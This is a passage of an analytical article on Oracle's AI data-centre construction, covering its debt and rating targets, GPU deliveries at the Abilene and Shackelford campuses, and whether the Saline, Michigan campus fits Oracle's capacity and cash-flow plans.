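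S&P and Moody's already had a negative outlook on Oracle's credit in April. Oracle now aims to keep its net debt below 3.5 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization from fiscal 2029. It also says that maintaining an investment-grade rating is a priority. The rating matters to the Saline bondholders and DTE because both rely on Oracle's guaranties.

### Abilene and Shackelford come first

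Between the end of May and September 10, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity with more than 300,000 GPUs, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. At that pace, it could equip 988 megawatts, Saline's capacity, in about four months if it had the finished buildings, power and chips.

At Abilene, Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs in the quarter ending in August. By September, it had handed over six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 75 percent of the campus's capacity. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there. Magouyrk said that customer acceptance, the final check before OpenAI starts using the machines, now took 24 hours. Acceptance should be faster in Michigan too, but that won't shorten the months of installation before it.

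On November 20, Oracle called Abilene "nearly complete." Epoch AI had listed the site as complete on November 1, possibly because it counted buildings that looked finished from above. Oracle originally expected to complete all eight buildings around mid-2026, so the campus is about five months late. A similar delay at Saline would fit within the extra year in DTE's contract.

Oracle described Shackelford as its next gigawatt-scale campus and expected the handover of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, the cabinets that hold the new chips, "in the coming weeks." Epoch AI had estimated that the first building would open in August 2027, more than half a year later. Either construction has gone much faster than the state filings indicated, or the first racks are a small part of a building that will take months to fill.

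Oracle also wrote that Shackelford was "fully permitted" but did not list the permits. The air permit for the gas plant is especially important because the campus is meant to generate its own electricity. Even with that permit, the plant might not be ready to run, and Oracle could install racks before it had enough power to use them all.

### Michigan's place in the order

Oracle did not mention Michigan in the November 20 statement. 财联社's report on the investor day does not name any campus but gives targets for Oracle's total capacity. Oracle expects to add 7 gigawatts in the next few years and have more than 10 by the end of fiscal 2028, on May 31, 2028.

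Saline is probably part of that 7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the four unfinished Stargate campuses with Oracle's chips account for about 5 gigawatts of IT power. Oracle also has other customers, including Meta. But Epoch AI does not expect any of the four campuses to be complete until November or December 2028, about half a year after Oracle's target date. Oracle may be counting buildings before their computers are running, or it may expect to finish much sooner.

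The target would be demanding in either case. To add 7 gigawatts in the 19 months after the investor day, Oracle would have to deliver about 1.1 gigawatts every quarter, roughly 30 percent more than it did in its record quarter. Leaving out Saline would make the target harder to reach.

Oracle has not published the order in which the other campuses will follow Shackelford. When analysts asked on the September call about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin, Magouyrk said work was going well at both sites and that neither would affect Oracle's revenue or profit forecasts for fiscal 2027. In New Mexico, Oracle was still seeking an air permit for its fuel cells, and a ServerNews headline reported that gas supply problems would delay the campus. In Wisconsin, Oracle was working with the power regulator on the grid supply.

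The Michigan campus is probably ahead of the one in New Mexico and close to the one in Wisconsin. The first Saline building was due in December 2026, while two Wisconsin buildings were only about half roofed in July. If the Saline building is running by mid-2027, Oracle will begin earning money from it around the start of fiscal 2028. Oracle left Michigan out of its November statement, but this is weak evidence of trouble because the statement covered the two campuses where deliveries were under way or only weeks off.

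A later opening could conflict with Oracle's financial plan. If Oracle used the whole extra year in DTE's contract, it might buy some of Saline's chips after May 2028, in the fiscal year for which it has promised lower spending. The equipment for one of the three buildings would cost about $9 billion to $13 billion, up to two fifths of that year's $30 billion target for free cash flow. Oracle may already have allowed for this. If it hasn't, it could miss the target, or wait longer to fill the building while paying rent on it.
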